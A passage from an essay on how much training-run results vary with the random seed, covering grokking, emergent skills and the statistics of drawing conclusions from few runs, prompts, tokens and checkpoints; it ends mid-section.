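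PolyPythias found only two outliers in fifty runs, which is reassuring but compatible with frequent splits on particular skills. Van der Wal and colleagues counted a run as an outlier if its accuracy on a test was more than two standard deviations from the average of the ten seeds. This rule is good at finding one very bad run but poor at finding a split. If three of the ten runs failed completely and the other seven all did equally well, the failures would be only about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, and the rule would flag none of them.

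### The same ability at different steps, or never

Baherwani and colleagues looked for particular skills in the same PolyPythias runs. They dated each skill to the midpoint between the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the model's top prediction and the checkpoint before it.

The seed mattered more for some skills than others. Even small models learned early to complete a word that had appeared before in the text. Identifying the recipient in a sentence that names two people, one of them the giver, was harder. At around 124 million parameters, the size of the model in which other researchers first studied this ability in detail, models from most seeds often lacked it. A researcher with one model of that size could conclude that such models have the ability or that they lack it, depending on the seed.

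The results also depended on the choice of prompt. All ten runs at 410 million parameters learned to copy the string ending in 9. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several copying prompts, the ability appeared at different steps for different prompts within the same run. Their follow-up analysis includes only seeds that could copy in every case, and this stricter definition of the skill reduced the success rate from ten out of ten to seven out of ten. One of the seven is seed 4, whose general accuracy dropped sharply in the analysis by van der Wal and colleagues, so a run can do badly overall and still have a given ability.

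A run that never learns a task has no learning step to include in an average. If a researcher leaves such runs out, a model size at which three seeds learn early and seven never learn can look faster than one at which all ten learn a little later. Comparisons of the average step therefore need to include the success rate.

The order of events can also change with the seed. Baherwani and colleagues trained a small transformer on an artificial task with sixteen output bits, each depending on a different set of input bits. The model learned the outputs one at a time, in sudden jumps, and the order differed between seeds. No output depends on another, so the model can learn them in any order. An induction head, by contrast, depends on a previous-token head, which is a reason to expect the two to form in the same order in every seed. Without such a dependence, an order seen in one run may be due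 to chance.

### When rounding decides the outcome

A change much smaller than a new seed can also lead a run to a different solution. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) partly trained a network, copied it, altered the copy slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness removed. Altering a single weight early in training reliably led the two networks to separate solutions. The same change had no such effect later in training.

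Kwok and colleagues call two solutions separate when the loss rises along the straight line between their weights, so that averaging the weights would give a worse network. The two networks can still perform equally well, so the result shows that early training is extremely sensitive, but not that this sensitivity affects what a model can do.

Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, found a case in which changing only the seed changed the result. Ootani further trained a published language model with only 11,856 parameters to add two digits and give the last digit of the sum. A run counted as grokking if it reached 70% accuracy on sums not used in training.

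Ootani then changed the number of processor threads from one to four, which affects only the order in which the computer adds up long lists of numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the last digits of the result. With rounding to three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

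Across 300 seeds, the change in order reversed the outcome for 49. Seed 57 went from 80% accuracy to zero, and seed 132 went from 25% to 100%. The overall success rate hardly changed, with 74 successes on one thread and 81 on four, because 28 runs changed from failure to success and 21 changed the other way. Ootani used McNemar's test to check whether the runs that changed favoured one direction, and found p = 0.39, so the experiment gives no good evidence that the number of threads affects the success rate.

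Ootani repeated the comparison with 100 seeds on a CPU and a GPU, using a setting at which most runs succeed. Runs succeeded for 86 seeds on the CPU and 85 on the GPU, but 19 seeds succeeded on one processor and failed on the other.

If the seed had no influence, two sets of runs with success rates of 74 and 81 in 300 would have different outcomes in about 115 of 300 pairs. Only 49 pairs differed, well under half as many, so the seed still carries a lot of information about whether a run will succeed. In the comparison of processors, unrelated runs would differ in about 25 of 100 pairs, and the observed number was 19. Changing the hardware therefore reshuffled the outcomes almost as much as drawing new seeds would have.

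The study also describes three findings that Ootani nearly believed and then had to give up:

- The model seemed unable to learn a harder task that combined multiplication and addition. Shown 40% of the possible problems instead of about 8%, it learned the task almost perfectly.
- Changing the number of threads seemed to cut the success rate from 95% to 55%. Paired comparisons over many seeds showed no such effect.
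- Using a GPU seemed to reduce success from 95% to 45%, and this effect also disappeared in paired comparisons.

Ootani presents all three as conclusions drawn from a single seed. The danger is real, but that description doesn't quite fit the first case, where all ten seeds failed. More seeds would only have confirmed the failure. The model learned the task only after the amount of training data was changed. Even a success rate measured over many seeds describes only one training recipe. On the simple addition task, the rate was 20% with no weight decay, 90% at a moderate level and zero at a high level.

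This study's results may not apply to larger models. The model is tiny, the tasks all have single-digit answers, and every seed began from the same pretrained weights, so the seed affected only which problems the model practised and in what order. The model also generalised soon after fitting the training problems. In ten runs that Ootani plotted, accuracy on practised problems was never far ahead of accuracy on new ones, which makes this a mild case of grokking compared with the million-step delay that Power and colleagues reported. All ten runs generalised, but the timing varied more than twofold, from about 320 to 760 passes through the data. Ootani leaves open whether rounding could matter in large models, where averaging over many more weights might cancel it out.

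### Steady averages and unsteady details

Results still vary between seeds in larger models, though often on only some of the measurements. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether models with 3 billion parameters improve if they first train briefly on artificial strings of brackets. In three seeds, the average test score improved by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a researcher with one seed could have reported either harm or benefit.

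*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast for 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with eight seeds. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when all the runs saw the data in the same order. Prediction error on Wikipedia text was relatively stable, as was accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage.

When only the seed changes in fine-tuning, some measurements can stay nearly constant while others vary widely. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a model with 35 billion parameters that learned to reason in Greek. With all three seeds, the model wrote all of its reasoning in Greek, and the average length stayed between 132 and 152 words. But the share of responses that lacked the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Changing the seed also affected accuracy more than any change to the data or training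 recipe in the study.

The features that stay stable across seeds mostly combine many small contributions, such as average loss or average accuracy on familiar kinds of data. Coarse phases and simple attention patterns also recur at similar steps, at least in small models that share a training schedule. One or a few runs can be enough to describe these features for a given recipe.

Individual answers, success on a hard skill and the exact step at which an ability appears vary between seeds because they aren't smoothed by averaging. They vary most when the model has barely enough parameters or data to learn the task, and researchers who study sudden transitions usually work close to that point. A paper making a claim about one of these outcomes should report its distribution over all runs, including those that never succeeded.

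## What three, five or ten runs can establish

If three runs of a training recipe all develop the same structure, the recipe can produce it but might still fail to for half of all seeds. The table gives four limits on what a study can show with a given number of runs. These limits apply when the runs are independent and differ only in seed, and the researcher reports all of them.

| Runs | Lowest plausible frequency, if every run shows the effect | Chance of missing an outcome that 10% of seeds produce | 95% margin around an average, in standard deviations | Smallest possible p-value, comparing this many runs with as many others |
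|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 73% | ±2.5 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 55% | 59% | ±1.2 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 74% | 35% | ±0.7 | 0.00001 |
| 20 | 86% | 12% | ±0.5 | below 0.00001 |
| 59 | 95% | 0.2% | ±0.3 | below 0.00001 |

### How often an outcome occurs

Suppose that a fraction p of all seeds would show an effect. The chance that n runs all show it is pⁿ, so a long unbroken series is unlikely when p is low. The one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the value at which that chance is 5%:

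p = 0.05^(1/n)

If all three of three runs show an effect, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the share of seeds that show it is 37%. If all ten of ten runs show it, the bound is 74%. To claim with the same confidence that at least 95% of seeds show the effect, a researcher needs 59 runs that all show it.

The same reasoning applies to outcomes that never appear. If none of n runs shows an outcome, the 95% upper bound on its frequency is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large (the "rule of three"). *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* applies this rule to a model that, before fine-tuning, produced no Greek reasoning in 1,000 answers, and concludes that the true share is at most 0.3%. That bound covers further answers from the same model, not new training runs. If three training runs show no failure, the failure rate across runs could still be as high as 63%.

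In a pilot experiment by Ootani, none of three seeds learned an arithmetic task, but when Ootani ran ten seeds, three learned it. The two results are compatible, since zero out of three is consistent with any success rate up to 63%. Even three out of ten gives a 95% interval from about 11% to 60%. Ootani therefore treats differences of less than about 30 percentage points between two ten-seed success rates as noise.

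A few runs can easily miss a rare outcome. If 10% of seeds produce some behaviour, the chance that none of five runs shows it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A researcher needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### The average of a quantity

For a quantity such as loss, or the step at which a transition occurs, the usual 95% interval for the average is

average ± t × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation between runs, and t is a multiplier that allows for the uncertainty in s. The multiplier is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. Going from three runs to five halves the margin, mostly because t shrinks.

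*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports accuracies of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 for three seeds of one recipe. Their mean is 73.8 and their standard deviation is 4.4, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 63 to 85. The standard deviation is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

The paper also suggests a different reading, in which most runs score about 76 and an occasional run collapses. In that case, the useful quantity is the collapse rate, not the average. One collapse in three runs is compatible with any rate from about 1% to 91%.

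The formula for the interval assumes that results follow a bell curve, and it can fail badly when they are bimodal. At size D in the earlier example, 70% of runs succeed, scoring about 90%, and the true average is 64.5%. Three runs will all succeed 34% of the time. The researcher will then calculate a narrow interval around 90% that doesn't contain the true average, and won't be able to detect the problem from the three scores.

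Real results can have a milder form of the same problem. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) analysed a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in seed. Most had similar accuracy, but a minority did much worse, and the lowest score was 8 points below the median. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds, so small samples usually make training look more consistent than it is.

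### Differences between two groups of runs

Suppose a team trains three models with a change to the recipe and three without it. A permutation test calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if the change had no effect. In that case, any three of the six results would be equally likely to belong to the changed recipe, and there are 20 ways to pick three from six. The strongest possible result is that one group takes all three top places. This happens in 2 of the 20 arrangements, one for each group, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.10, however large the difference between the groups. The minimum falls to 0.029 with four runs per group and to 2/252, or 0.008, with five.

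Other tests give smaller p-values from the same runs by assuming more. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (Apte, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared a new optimizer with AdamW, a standard one. On models with 125 million parameters, three seeds of AdamW reached losses of 3.354, 3.348 and 3.348, and three seeds of the new optimizer reached 3.318, 3.320 and 3.316. A permutation test on these six numbers gives p = 0.10, and an ordinary t-test gives about 0.0002. The t-test takes into account that the gap between the groups is far larger than the spread within each, but it assumes that losses follow a bell curve. That assumption is reasonable for average loss but not for a skill that some seeds learn and others don't.

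Another common method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the available runs with replacement and measures how much the average changes. It can give false confidence when there are few runs. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) uses four seeds and warns that a bootstrap interval excluding zero shows only that those four runs agree. If all four differences are positive, every possible resample also has a positive average, so the interval must exclude zero. But four differences would all have the same sign one time in eight by chance. Knopov and Shvai calculated that with two runs on each side, and noise mainly from variation between seeds, a bootstrap interval labelled 95% includes a true difference of zero only about two-thirds of the time.

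### Effect size and power

A p-value doesn't measure how large a difference is. Researchers can express an effect size in natural units, such as training steps or percentage points, or as a ratio to the standard deviation between seeds. The choice can change how large the difference looks. In the comparison above, the new optimizer's advantage over AdamW was 0.032 nats, which is about eleven times the standard deviation within each group but only 1% of the loss.

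An effect's size in natural units shows whether it matters, and its ratio to the variation between runs shows how many runs it takes to detect. Before training, a researcher should decide on the smallest effect that would matter, based on how the result will be used and the consequences of a mistake. For example, if a developer tests a model every 1,000 steps, a 50-step shift in a transition will rarely affect the testing schedule, even if enough runs could show that the shift is real.

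For reinforcement learning, where models learn by trial and error, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explained how to choose the number of seeds that gives a study enough power. For a comparison of two averages at the usual 5% significance level, a standard approximation for 80% power is

runs per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between runs / difference)²

Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 runs per group, and detecting half that difference takes four times as many. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* uses a stricter target of 90% power. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the study would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to confirm its largest effect of 6.3 points and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points, both more than the researchers had the resources to run.

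Comparisons of success rates usually need even more runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares networks with and without memory on tasks in a simulated grid world. Detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in the share of seeds that learn would take 93 seeds, and detecting a 5-point difference would take 369. The pilot had three seeds, which could only have supported a claim of a gap of about 20 points or more.

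Evaluating each run more times is sometimes better than adding runs. In this study, much of the uncertainty about whether a seed had learned came from the evaluation, and three further evaluations of each run would cut the number of seeds required from 93 to 46.

### Why significant results from small studies are too large

Low power also distorts the effects a study detects. Suppose that a change to training shifts a score by one standard deviation, and that the researcher already knows the standard deviation. With three runs per group, the estimated difference has a standard error of √(2/3), or 0.82 standard deviations. To be significant, the estimate must be at least 1.96 times that, or 1.6 standard deviations. Every significant result in the right direction will therefore overstate the true effect by at least 60%.

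| Runs per group | Power | Smallest significant estimate | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 35% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 61% | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 89% | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The estimates are in standard deviations, and the true value is 1 in every row. If researchers publish only significant results, three-run studies of this effect will report it at about twice its real size. Anyone who uses the published figure to plan a replication will train too few models, because detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs. Testing many outcomes and reporting the strongest adds to the exaggeration.

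Researchers can also be misled without running a significance test if they follow up whichever pattern looks most striking. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry trained on datasets of different sizes. With the original seed, the test error fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the dataset grew, which looked like a steady benefit from more data. The team then trained three new seeds at each size, and the average error of these runs was about 0.040 at every size.

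### Failing to find a difference

Researchers sometimes want to show that a change makes no difference, for example that filtering the data doesn't delay a transition. A non-significant result from a few runs is poor evidence for this, because a small study would probably miss a moderate effect. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) notes that its three seeds can establish "the absence of a *large* effect, not the absence of an effect".

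Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test assumes that two methods differ by a meaningful amount until the data show otherwise. The researcher chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and declares the methods equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin. Knopov and Shvai applied this test to two ways of training an image model, using two runs of each and measuring how well the models separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average scores differed by less than 0.006, which was inside the margin of 0.01. But the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, almost four times as wide as the range that counted as equivalent, so the test could not declare the methods equivalent.

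At the noise level Knopov and Shvai estimated, an experiment with two runs per method would have about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence, even if the methods were identical. Raising that chance to 80% would take 12 runs per method, or about 42 if the true difference equalled the observed one. They call 12 an order-of-magnitude estimate because it depends on a standard deviation estimated from four runs.

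The usual advice is to begin with a pilot. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running about ten seeds, estimating the standard deviation, choosing the smallest improvement of interest and calculating the number of runs from those two figures. Knopov and Shvai tested a version with five pilot runs per group on their 1,000 classifiers. About two-thirds of the pilots led to an experiment that was too small, and the procedure succeeded 60% to 66% of the time instead of the intended 80%. A small sample underestimates the spread more often than it overestimates it, and most of these pilots also did not include the worst seeds. Planning with a cautiously high estimate of the spread brought the success rate close to the target but required more runs.

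### Comparing runs that share a seed

Researchers can sometimes get more from the same number of runs by using each seed twice, once with a change and once without, and analysing the difference within each pair. If a seed tends to do well under both conditions, its luck cancels out. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the variance of the average difference over n pairs as

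(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) / n

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations under the two conditions and ρ is the correlation between results that share a seed. When the standard deviations are equal, pairing is worth as much as multiplying the number of runs by 1/(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.9 makes each run worth ten unpaired ones, zero correlation gives no benefit, and a negative correlation makes the estimate less precise.

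Sharma found large benefits from pairing runs by seed in a simulated economy where a government learns to set taxes, with and without a universal basic income. In one version, wealth inequality with basic income had a correlation of 0.96 with inequality without it across 22 shared seeds. Basic income reduced inequality by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paired 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027, whereas treating the same 44 runs as unrelated gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Sharma suggests that learning settles into one of a few tax regimes and that the seed largely determines which. Pairing works well in such cases, provided that the change being tested doesn't move runs from one regime to another.

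In neural network training, the correlation can be much lower. Sharing a seed helps only if it gives both runs something in common, such as the same initial weights or order of data, and even then small differences can grow during training. In Ootani's results, described earlier, success or failure correlated at about 0.58 between runs that had the same seed but used different numbers of processor threads. By a rough calculation, each paired run was therefore as informative as about 2.4 unpaired ones. Between a CPU and a GPU, the correlation was only 0.23, which reduces that figure to about 1.3. In the image models that Knopov and Shvai studied, the two methods' scores for individual images correlated at 0.878 with matching seeds and 0.876 with different seeds. This suggests that pairing had no benefit, although there were only two seeds per method.

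The exact McNemar test is a natural way to analyse paired runs with binary outcomes. It ignores seeds that give the same outcome under both conditions. If the change has no effect on the success rate, each remaining seed is as likely to have gained the ability as to have lost it.

Suppose that 8 of 20 seeds learn a task under the old recipe and 14 of the same 20 learn it under the new one. The result of the test depends on how many seeds changed:

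| Seeds that gained the ability | Seeds that lost it | Seeds with the same outcome | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 14 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 12 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 0.11 |

In the top row, the chance of six coin tosses all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.03. Fisher's exact test, which is unpaired, gives 0.11 for all three rows because it uses only the totals of 8 and 14. Pairing therefore helps when most seeds give the same outcome under both recipes. It adds almost nothing in the bottom row, where outcomes change nearly as often as they would between unrelated runs.

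The paired test needs at least six seeds that changed, all in the same direction, to reach p < 0.05. Five pairs are too few, although an unpaired permutation test with five runs in each group can reach that threshold.

### When a few runs are enough

Some effects are so complete that formal statistics add little. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, fine-tuned a language model with 32 billion parameters to score well on a measure of teaching quality. The model planned five learning activities for each student and made five choices about how to teach each one. After fine-tuning, it made the same choices for all five activities in every plan they tested, including those for 200 students who were not in the training data. The original model never produced such a plan for the 589 training cases.

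The study trained one model for each condition and didn't fix the seed, but it repeated the fine-tuning with four sizes of adapter (the small set of added weights that fine-tuning adjusts). The model collapsed completely each time. If the four sizes count as repetitions, the lower bound on how often the collapse happens is only 47%. The argument for a higher rate depends on knowing the cause. The measure scored each activity separately, so the highest-scoring plan repeated the best choices five times, and every training example had that form. A model that learned its training examples would be expected to collapse.

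This argument supports the claim that such fine-tuning usually causes collapse, but not that it always does. If one run in five didn't collapse, a set of four runs would still all collapse 41% of the time. The evidence for smaller effects in the same study is weaker. The share of the weight change in the model's output layer ranged from 75% with the smallest adapter to 93% with the largest, but Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz acknowledge that they can't separate differences between adapter sizes from chance.

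A few runs can also overturn a conclusion. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, results from three seeds led the researchers to withdraw five conclusions they had already written down. The one accuracy effect that survived was a 6.9-point difference between training recipes (permutation p = 0.0008). This difference is smaller than the 7.7-point range between seeds, but the researchers estimated it from 15 separately trained models.

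### Borrowing noise estimates from smaller runs

When a large run is too expensive to repeat, researchers can measure the noise on small runs and use it to judge the large one. Apte and colleagues did this for their optimizer. Their longest runs with 772 million parameters took 120,000 steps, so they trained only one per setting. To estimate the noise, they trained the 125-million-parameter model for 5,000 steps with three seeds for each of four optimizers. They report a standard deviation of at most 0.006 nats.

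Three seeds are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, but four groups of three give a better estimate if all the optimizers are equally noisy. Combining the printed losses gives a standard deviation of about 0.004, with a 95% upper limit of about 0.008. The standard deviation of the difference between two single runs is √2 times as large, so it should be about 0.006, with an upper limit of about 0.012.

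On the larger model, the new optimizer beat AdamW by 0.049 nats at the shortest training length and 0.022 at the longest. If the noise is no greater than on the small model, the 0.049 gap is convincing even at the upper limit of the noise estimate. The 0.022 gap is convincing at the central estimate but is less than twice the upper limit. The paper states that all its reported gaps are several times larger than the noise, which isn't quite right. On the small model at the longest training length, the new optimizer beat an older schedule-free optimizer by only 0.005 nats.

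A gap can come from differences in tuning as well as from seed noise. Apte and colleagues tuned AdamW's learning rate for each training length on the small model but reused one setting for every length on the large model. Repeating the small runs can't show how much this difference in tuning affected the comparison.

A borrowed estimate is only useful if the large run is about as noisy as the small ones, and several things can prevent that:

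- **The measurement may differ.** Knopov and Shvai examined 25 separately pretrained copies of BERT on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The standard deviation between copies was 0.2 percentage points on one test and 6.1 on the other. Noise in loss is also a poor guide to noise in a particular ability, as the unstable benchmark scores in *Physics of Language Models* showed.
- **The settings may differ.** *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that variation in loss between seeds was up to three times larger with high learning rates or small batches. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), five seeds of a 111-million-parameter model gave almost identical losses under most settings. But when the learning rate stayed at its highest value, some runs had sudden spikes in loss and never fully recovered.
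- **The size may matter.** In the PolyPythias runs, the timing of phases was consistent in models of up to 160 million parameters and far less so at 410 million.

Some methods save compute by not repeating full runs, but they capture only part of the randomness. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), for example, used single runs and estimated the noise by repeating the last 10% of one 1.6-billion-parameter run on three different sets of data. The average test score had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. All three versions shared the first 90% of training, so this figure doesn't measure how much runs from separate seeds would differ. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much scores fluctuate between the last few checkpoints of a single run, which takes almost no extra compute but has the same limitation.

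Varying only the initial weights or only the data order can produce nearly all the variation between runs, at least for loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five models with 300 million parameters in each of three ways. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did.

None of these methods works well for an ability that only some runs ever gain. Small models may all fail, which gives a standard deviation close to zero, while models a few times larger succeed with some seeds and fail with others. A researcher who applied the small models' standard deviation to one successful large run would wrongly conclude that another seed would almost certainly succeed too.

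## Why prompts, tokens and checkpoints are not extra runs

A researcher with only one run can still collect a lot of data from it, such as answers to 10,000 prompts, internal activity at millions of tokens, or measurements at 154 checkpoints. Like the repeated evaluations in fine-tuning studies, these data don't show how much the result would change with another seed. Counting repeated measurements of one run as separate replicates is called pseudoreplication.

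Whether prompts count as replicates depends on the claim. A developer deciding whether to release a particular model needs to know how that model responds to other prompts, so prompts are the right replicates. A researcher who claims that a training recipe produces some behaviour needs more runs of the recipe. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *The MultiBERTs* between an artifact (one trained model) and the procedure that produced it. They trained BERT 25 times so that researchers could draw conclusions about the procedure.

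### What runs and prompts each contribute to the error

Suppose that average scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ_run, and that individual answers within a run vary with standard deviation σ_item. If R runs each answer m prompts of their own, the variance of the overall average is

σ_run² / R + σ_item² / (R × m)

More prompts reduce only the second term. The table assumes a run spread of 5 percentage points and an item spread of 50 points, which is the spread of right-or-wrong answers when a model is right half the time.

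| Runs | Prompts per run | Standard error calculated from pooled answers | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

With one run, the true standard error never falls below 5 points, however many prompts the researcher uses. Collecting the same total of 10,000 answers from five runs instead cuts the standard error by more than half.

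The error bar in the second row is ten times too small, so false discoveries are very common. If a researcher trained two models with the same recipe but different seeds, gave each 10,000 prompts and tested the difference as if every answer were independent, the difference would be significant at the 5% level about 85% of the time.

In this example, differences between runs account for 1% of the variance in individual answers, but 10,000 answers from one run are still only as informative about the recipe as one answer from each of 100 runs.

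Pseudoreplication does little harm when runs barely differ. In Jordan's fully trained image classifiers, the real differences in quality between runs had a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. With a spread that small, the error bar calculated from the answers would be almost correct. But a researcher with a single run can't estimate the spread between runs, and so can't tell whether the error bar is accurate.

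### When all runs answer the same prompts

In practice, researchers usually give every run the same test. Some prompts are hard for all the runs, and averaging over runs doesn't remove the effect of having chosen those prompts. The item variance then has two parts, the difficulty that all runs share and a remainder specific to each run and prompt:

σ_run² / R + σ_difficulty² / m + σ_remainder² / (R × m)

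For five runs and 2,000 shared prompts, the standard error is between 2.3 points (if no difficulty is shared) and 2.5 points (if all of it is). The difference matters much more on short tests. With 24 prompts, as in the original set of misalignment questions, the standard error for five runs could be as high as 10.4 points, and in that case no number of extra runs would bring it below 10.2.

The difficulty term applies only if the claim extends to prompts outside this test. Even then, much of it cancels when a researcher compares two recipes on the same prompts.

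Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap to account for variation in both runs and test items. Each round draws runs and test items with replacement, then scores all the drawn runs on the same drawn items. The spread of the average scores over many rounds estimates the total uncertainty. If two recipes start from the same pretrained models, the method keeps each pair of runs together. With only one run, every draw would return that run, so the estimate would include no variation between runs. With three, the method would have the weaknesses of small bootstraps described earlier.

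### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model can estimate these sources of variation together. It has fixed effects, such as the difference between two recipes, which the researcher wants to know individually. It also has random effects, such as those of runs and prompts, which it treats as draws from a larger population. A suitable model for comparing two recipes would be

score = average + recipe effect + run effect + prompt effect + remainder

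Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, used mixed-effects models to evaluate a fine-tuning method that had set a record for summarising news articles. The best model trained with the new method scored 44.72, compared with 44.15 for the best baseline (p < 0.0001), on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary.

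They then used all 30 combinations of three regularisation strengths, two types of noise and five seeds. The average score fell to 41.06, about 3 points below the baseline, because the method depended heavily on regularisation strength. The table shows how much each factor contributed to the variation in individual summaries' scores. The last column is the square root of the variance that Hagmann and colleagues report, converted to points.

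| Source of variation | Share of variance | Standard deviation in points |
|---|---|---|
| Article | 56% | 9.6 |
| Regularisation strength | 15% | 5.0 |
| Seed | 0.7% | 1.1 |
| Type of noise | 0.3% | 0.7 |
| Remainder | 27% | 6.8 |

Hagmann and colleagues call the seed's contribution negligible, which is true for the score of a single summary. But averaging over a large test set reduces the variation between articles, not between seeds. The seed spread of 1.1 points is about twice the best model's 0.57-point gain. That spread is a rough estimate from five seeds, and the baseline varied far less, by under 0.2 points across 18 seeds.

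The model behind the paper's significance test also lacks a random effect for each run, though it has one for each article, so it treats many scores from one run as separate evidence about the method. A claim about future runs needs the run effect in the formula above. If there is only one run per recipe, no statistical model can separate the run effect from the recipe effect, because the two always occur together.

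When every run answers the same prompts, a simpler method leads to essentially the same conclusion about runs. The researcher averages each run's scores into one number and compares those numbers using the small-sample methods described earlier.

### Tokens from the same response

Tokens within a response are often even more alike than answers to different prompts, because neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context. The resemblance can be strong enough to identify which response a token came from. One test used the internal activity of R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, at more than 10,000 tokens from its responses to 50 exam questions. A simple classifier, trained on four-fifths of the tokens at a time, matched the remaining tokens to their responses with over 90% accuracy, compared with 2% for guessing. Another type of classifier reached 65%, so the exact figure depends on the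 method.

Tokens from the same response resemble each other, which can invalidate an experiment. Suppose a researcher trains a classifier to predict, from the activity at one token, whether the model's final answer will be wrong. If tokens from the same response are in both the training and test data, the classifier can score well by recognising the response, without learning any general sign of error.

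One remedy is to average the tokens of each response and treat the response as one observation. Another is to keep all tokens from a response on the same side of each split in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest.

For a claim about training, the researcher must treat the run as the unit of analysis. A classifier fitted to one run usually can't be applied to another, because models trained from different seeds arrange their internal activity differently. The researcher can instead fit a separate classifier in each run, without splitting any response between training and test data, and treat each classifier's accuracy as one observation.

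Pooling can also make a result that varies between runs look conclusive. Suppose a measure rises with accuracy in 11 of 20 runs and falls in the other nine. If each run supplies 10,000 tokens, 110,000 tokens come from runs where the measure rises and 90,000 from runs where it falls. A test that treats the tokens as independent will give an extremely small p-value. Counting runs instead gives a split of 11 to 9, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.82).

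### Why drifting curves correlate

Checkpoints have the additional problem of autocorrelation. Most measurements at one checkpoint are close to those at the next, because the weights at step 2,000 are the weights at step 1,000 plus a thousand updates. Two quantities that both drift during training can correlate strongly even when they are unrelated.

The standard illustration uses random walks, which are series where each value equals the previous one plus a random step. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 values long. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level found a relationship in 76% of the pairs. When they tested the changes between consecutive values instead, the figure was 8%. For the original values, the figure rose to 96% when they used five unrelated series to explain a sixth.

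Longer series don't solve this. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the correlation between two long, unrelated random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49. For independent observations, that standard deviation would shrink towards zero as the series grew. Zhu and Xie also tested distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and detects curved relationships as well as straight ones. Its average for unrelated walks was 0.51 with 50 values and 0.50 with 5,000.

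Using ranks instead of raw values doesn't help much either. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (Xie and Zhu, 2026) found that standard tests of rank correlation gave false positives about 94% of the time in simulations with 2,000 values. For Spearman's coefficient, the most common rank correlation, the usual significance threshold was 0.04, but keeping false positives to 5% would have required a threshold of about 0.81.

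Permutation tests that shuffle the time points fail for the same reason. Shuffling removes the drift, so the test compares the match between two smooth curves with the match between jumbled ones, and almost any pair of smooth curves will seem unusually well matched.

Autocorrelation is less damaging when a series keeps returning to a fixed level. For two unrelated series of this kind, *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) notes that the correlation follows a bell curve centred on zero when the series are long. Granger and Newbold give a formula for its variance, due to Kendall:

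(1 + φ₁φ₂) / (T × (1 − φ₁φ₂))

T is the number of time points, and φ₁ and φ₂ are the correlations between neighbouring values in each series. If both correlations are 0.9, a run's 154 checkpoints are equivalent to about 16 independent observations. However, many training curves follow a trend rather than fluctuating around a fixed level. Loss falls and weights often grow throughout a run, and these trends can produce strong correlations even more reliably than random walks do.

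### Removing the drift

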